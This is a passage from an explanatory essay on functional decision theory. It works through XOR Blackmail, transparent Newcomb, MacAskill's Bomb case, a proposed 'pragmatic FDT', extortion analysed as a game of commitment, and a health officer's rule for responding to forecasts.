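In the last line, *P* is the agent's beliefs and *G* is a map of what depends on what, including which predictions depend on her procedure. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) is the output of that procedure when she has observed *x*. She imagines this output changing, along with everything that depends on it. Because *x* is an input to the procedure and she doesn't hold it fixed, she can conclude that she would never have observed *x* if the output had been different.

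Suppose two homeowners with termites have both refused to pay the predictor $1,000, one following CDT and the other FDT. The CDT homeowner thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and would now be $1,000 poorer. That would require a mistake by the predictor, who never makes one. The FDT homeowner thinks that if she had paid, the predictor would not have sent the letter, and she would still have termites. She refused because following a procedure that pays would bring her more letters without making termites any less likely.

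### Before reading the message

Soares and Fallenstein call a decision theory *updateless* if it chooses a rule before considering the agent's observations, then applies that rule to whatever she observes. David Gauthier argued for choosing among rules in 1994, and Christopher Meacham proposed a related theory in 2010. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, combines this idea with the one about predicted procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses among rules, although they say it differs from the formula above only in certain problems with several agents.

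An agent can adopt one of these ideas without the other. Suppose a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. He predicts the system's behavior from a copy of its original code, but the system can still rewrite itself to make paying impossible.

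Under CDT, the system has no reason to rewrite itself to refuse payment, even if it chooses a rule for all future threats. The prediction depends on the old copy, which the system cannot influence now, and if the threat comes, paying will cost less than refusing. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system might even spend $49 million to avoid the rewriting. Under Dai's theory, the system assumes that the copy reaches the same conclusion as it does, so it expects that if it rewrites itself, the researcher will have foreseen this and will not release the virus.

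An updateless agent also has to decide which of her beliefs to set aside. The homeowner evaluates her rules using the 1 percent chance of termites she assigned before the letter, but she also uses what the letter taught her about the predictor. She may never have held that combination of beliefs. If she went back further, she might reach a time when she had never heard of such predictors, or was wrong about how much damage termites do. In XOR Blackmail this hardly matters, because refusing is the better rule for any chance of termites below 100 percent. In other problems the choice of starting beliefs could decide the answer, and none of these theories has an agreed method for choosing them.

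### A full box and a live bomb

In Gary Drescher's 2006 version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the second box only if he predicted that the participant would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. She sees that both are full. Under CDT and EDT alike, she takes both boxes, because she gets $1,001,000 if she does and only $1,000,000 if she leaves the $1,000 behind.

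FDT recommends taking only the box with the million. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and anyone who sees an empty box takes the $1,000. The average winnings are:

- leave the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010
- take both on seeing two full boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once she is there. Many people think she should pay even though she is already safe by then. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she is in the same position as someone looking at two full boxes, and that people judge the two cases differently because of how the cases are described. But the passenger has made a promise to someone who saved her life. If that is why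 people think she should pay, their opinion does not support leaving $1,000 in a box.

Schwarz holds that it is rational to take both boxes when they are full, although almost everyone who takes one leaves with $1 million and most people who take both leave with $1,000. In his view, one-boxers end up richer because the situation rewards irrational people. He also thinks that someone should obviously pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to whether people take one box, which anyone can do, and not to how they reason.

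In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case, called Bomb, in which following the better rule has a much worse result. You must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which you would take. She put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one, and she left a note saying that she had predicted this. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you do.

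Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking the left box. People who would go left on reading the note almost never find a bomb, so they pay nothing, while people who would go right almost always pay $100. Going left is therefore the better rule unless you value your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. But you can already see the bomb in the left box, so if you go left, the predictor will have made one of her rare mistakes and you will burn to death to save $100.

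MacAskill thinks this refutes FDT, since someone who knows for certain what will result from each of her acts should choose the better result. Defenders reply that the rule nearly always saves money and only rarely leads to death. That is a good reason to have the rule and to bind yourself to it before the predictor makes her prediction. It is much less clearly a reason to take the bomb if you failed to bind yourself and are still free to choose. We saw the same difference between the decision theory that a policy-maker should teach and the one that a participant should use.

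Anyone who accepts the averages as a reason to leave the $1,000 in the visible box cannot easily reject them in Bomb, where they are more lopsided. She could reply that she might be the simulation, in which case going left harms nobody and keeps the bomb away from the real person. But this is Neal's argument about nearly perfect predictors, which a follower of CDT can also use. It does not help someone who is sure she is real.

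An outcome can be settled and still depend on a decision, as in Hieronymi's example of the friend who foresees an adoption. A commenter in an online discussion, *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, objects that asking which box you should take is meaningless because the simulation has already settled the answer. By that reasoning, asking what anyone should do in a deterministic world would also be meaningless.

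### When two processes count as the same

To apply FDT, an agent must know which predictions depend on her decision procedure. MacAskill argues that this question may have no definite answer. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the same function as ours if its users read the minus sign as "positive", and a different function if they read it as we do. Under FDT, a rational choice could then depend on how people interpret a symbol, which seems odd.

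He also objects that FDT's advice must change suddenly. A predictor might judge people only by nationality, because Scots usually take one box and the English usually take both. He learns nothing about how a particular person reasons, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor slowly improved his methods until he was simulating people, FDT would at some point switch to recommending one box, even though his predictions might be no more accurate than before.

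*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that defends FDT, concedes that a full statement of the theory needs a measure of similarity between algorithms. It also needs an account of what would be true if a procedure gave an output that it logically cannot give, and nobody has a satisfactory one. In simple problems it is usually obvious what depends on what, but those dependencies are specified by the person who wrote the problem, not derived from the theory.

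Supporters cannot claim that FDT always produces the most utility. The online essay *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded such cases by claiming only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the result depends only on how she behaves in the problem. A reply to the essay, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, defends this restriction and argues that critics would never examine any other way of making decisions so strictly.

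The restriction is reasonable, since for any theory one could invent a government that tortures its followers, but it is hard to define. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. Punishment depends only on behavior, yet that agent always loses and others may win. The restriction does not exclude Bomb, where the predictor responds only to what people would do.

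### Pragmatic FDT

In 2026 a decision theorist proposed a version called pragmatic FDT, which avoids the question of when two algorithms are really the same. An agent who uses it takes four steps:

1. She works out which act CDT recommends and how much she can expect from it. This act is her default.
2. She looks for processes elsewhere in the world that probably match her own decision process.
3. For each match, she finds the rule that would be best if choosing it also fixed what the matching process does. She allows for the chance that the match is not real, in which case the world behaves as CDT assumes.
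4. She adopts the best of these rules if it beats the default. Otherwise she takes the default act.

Two processes match if we can translate the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other. The foreign calculator matches ours because adding or removing a minus sign converts one's answer to the other's. A partial match is enough if it covers the decision being made. The agent looks for matches as an engineer would, by comparing code, trying many inputs or checking a predictor's record, if possible with randomized trials.

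When the predictor simulates the agent, she finds a match and takes one box. When the predictor relies on a gene or on nationality, she finds no match and takes both boxes, because her decision can't change either trait. The sudden change that worried MacAskill occurs at the point where she finds a match she can use. This answers the nationality objection well, but it makes her choice depend on her skill at finding matches, so two people with the same evidence may choose differently because only one of them recognizes the match.

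The first step also leaves a gap. Suppose she is 50 percent sure that the predictor simulates her, and otherwise gives the million a probability *m* of being there. By the third step, taking one box is worth $500,000 + $500,000*m*. The default of taking both is worth $1,000,000*m* + $1,000 if she calculates it as CDT does. If *m* is 0, taking one box is far better. But a person who has always taken one box may be almost certain that the million is there. If *m* is 1, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and the default $1,001,000, so by the fourth step she should take both. To avoid this, she has to assume that a simulation would copy the default too when she calculates its value.

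The objection from Bomb still applies to Pragmatic FDT. Its defense is that taking the bomb is a loss that comes with following a good policy, and that people routinely accept such losses in games.

### Extortion as a game

That defense relies on the distinction between predicting what someone *will* do and predicting what she *would* do in a given situation. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the predictor predicts what the participant will do and keeps the result hidden. When the boxes are transparent, he predicts what she would do if she saw a full box, and if she would take both, she probably never sees one. The predictors in XOR Blackmail and Bomb also have to know how someone would respond to a message they may never send.

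Forecasters who look for a fixed point need the same kind of knowledge, because the response function covers forecasts they will never announce.

According to the 2026 proposal, a predictor who acts on what someone would have done is in effect another player, so the problem becomes a game about commitment. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes a reader with a similar view, who guesses that game theorists would give the right answers once someone had fully specified these problems.

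A blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss is a good test of this claim. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret and cost him and his victim $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, she can stop it only by paying him $1,000. He starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. Under CDT and EDT she pays, since the program is already running. Under FDT she refuses, because he would not have started the program against someone who refuses.

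Suppose instead that there is no prediction and he simply moves first. Game theorists usually solve such a game backwards, starting with her choice. Once the program is running, she loses less by paying, so she will pay, and he therefore starts it. If he saw her bind herself to refuse beforehand, he would not start it. A reliable prediction of her rule has the same effect. The claim is therefore right about extortion, and it explains why a refusal that looks foolish after the threat can be part of a sensible plan.

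The plan works only if the blackmailer rarely makes mistakes. If he wrongly threatens a fraction *e* of the people who would refuse, refusing costs $1,000,000*e* on average, while paying always costs $1,000. With *e* at 0.09 percent, refusing costs $900, so FDT recommends it. At 0.11 percent, refusing costs $1,100, so FDT recommends paying.

The arithmetic would be the same if a fraction *e* of blackmailers threatened everyone, whatever they predicted. A blackmailer has a motive to become one of them, because if he can commit himself to starting the program regardless, and the victim knows it, she does better to pay. Each wants to set a rule that the other has to accept, and FDT does not determine who succeeds. The better rule for the victim also depends on the size of the demand. In the virus case, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million if the threat comes, so refusing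 is better as long as fewer than two thirds of such threats would come even if the blackmailer predicted a refusal.

The claim is weaker as a general account of predictors. One can describe any predictor as a player by inventing goals that fit his behavior. The 2026 proposal turns Bomb into a case of extortion only by adding that the predictor loses something when people go left despite a bomb. Game theory also doesn't settle what to do when a commitment has failed to deter. Solving a game backwards excludes any plan that a player would not want to carry out when the time came, unless she has actually bound herself to it. By that standard, someone who is still free to choose should pay the blackmailer and avoid the bomb, as Schwarz and MacAskill think.

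### A response rule for the health officer

The health officer can also choose her rule before the forecasters announce anything. Suppose they want to announce a single number that will be correct once she has read it. They announce 0.2 if she commits to imposing restrictions regardless of the forecast, and 0.8 if she commits to doing nothing. Her commitment changes the announcement, but she gains nothing from that change itself, because the forecast affects the outbreak only through what she does. Imposing restrictions is still better after she has read 0.2.

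A well-chosen rule for responding to forecasts can make an informative forecast possible. Suppose half of all outbreaks are grave, and only the forecasters can tell which. Restrictions lower the probability of a severe outbreak from 0.9 to 0.5 in grave outbreaks and from 0.3 to 0.2 in mild ones. If she restricts only when the forecast is above 0.5, no forecast for a grave outbreak can be correct. A forecast above 0.5 leads her to restrict, which lowers the probability to 0.5, and any other forecast leaves it at 0.9. If she instead restricts whenever the forecast is above 0.4, the forecasters can correctly announce 0.5 for grave outbreaks and 0.3 for mild ones. She then restricts only in grave outbreaks, and her average loss is 50, compared with 55 if she always restricts and 60 if she never does.

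She doesn't need FDT to keep to this rule, because she can infer from a forecast of 0.5 that the outbreak is grave and that she should restrict. But forecasters who want restrictions for reasons of their own can get them by announcing 0.5 every time. If she ignored the forecast and always restricted, they would have no such reason to mislead her. This would protect her as never paying protects the homeowner, but it would leave her worse off by 5 per outbreak.

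Committing to a rule does not change the no-action forecast, which is 0.9 or 0.3 whatever she intends to do. Nor does it change option-by-option forecasts, provided that announcing the rule affects the outbreak only through her actions. A rule she keeps secret will not change any forecast unless the forecasters can predict it. If they calculate the as-usual forecast from old records, a new rule affects it only as new outbreaks are added to those records.

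She can gain by committing herself to an act she will later want to avoid only if somebody else acts on a prediction of her rule. Take the ministry that sends medical teams to officers who it predicts will restrict, and suppose it now publishes the list before they decide. With a team on its way, her expected loss is 20 if she does nothing and 30 if she restricts. Without one, it is 80 if she does nothing and 90 if she restricts. The ministry predicts what she would do on learning that a team was coming, and it is right 90 percent of the time. Her average losses, if she does nothing whenever no team is coming, are:

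- restrict on learning that a team is coming: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 80 = 35
- do nothing on learning that a team is coming: 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 80 = 74

Before the ministry makes its prediction, she should commit to restricting under CDT as well, if the ministry will take notice of her commitment. Once the list is out and her district is on it, she should do nothing under CDT and EDT, which saves the 10. Under FDT, she should restrict if the ministry based its prediction on how she reasons. If the ministry based it on her age and training, her rule had no influence on the list, and she should do nothing under FDT too.
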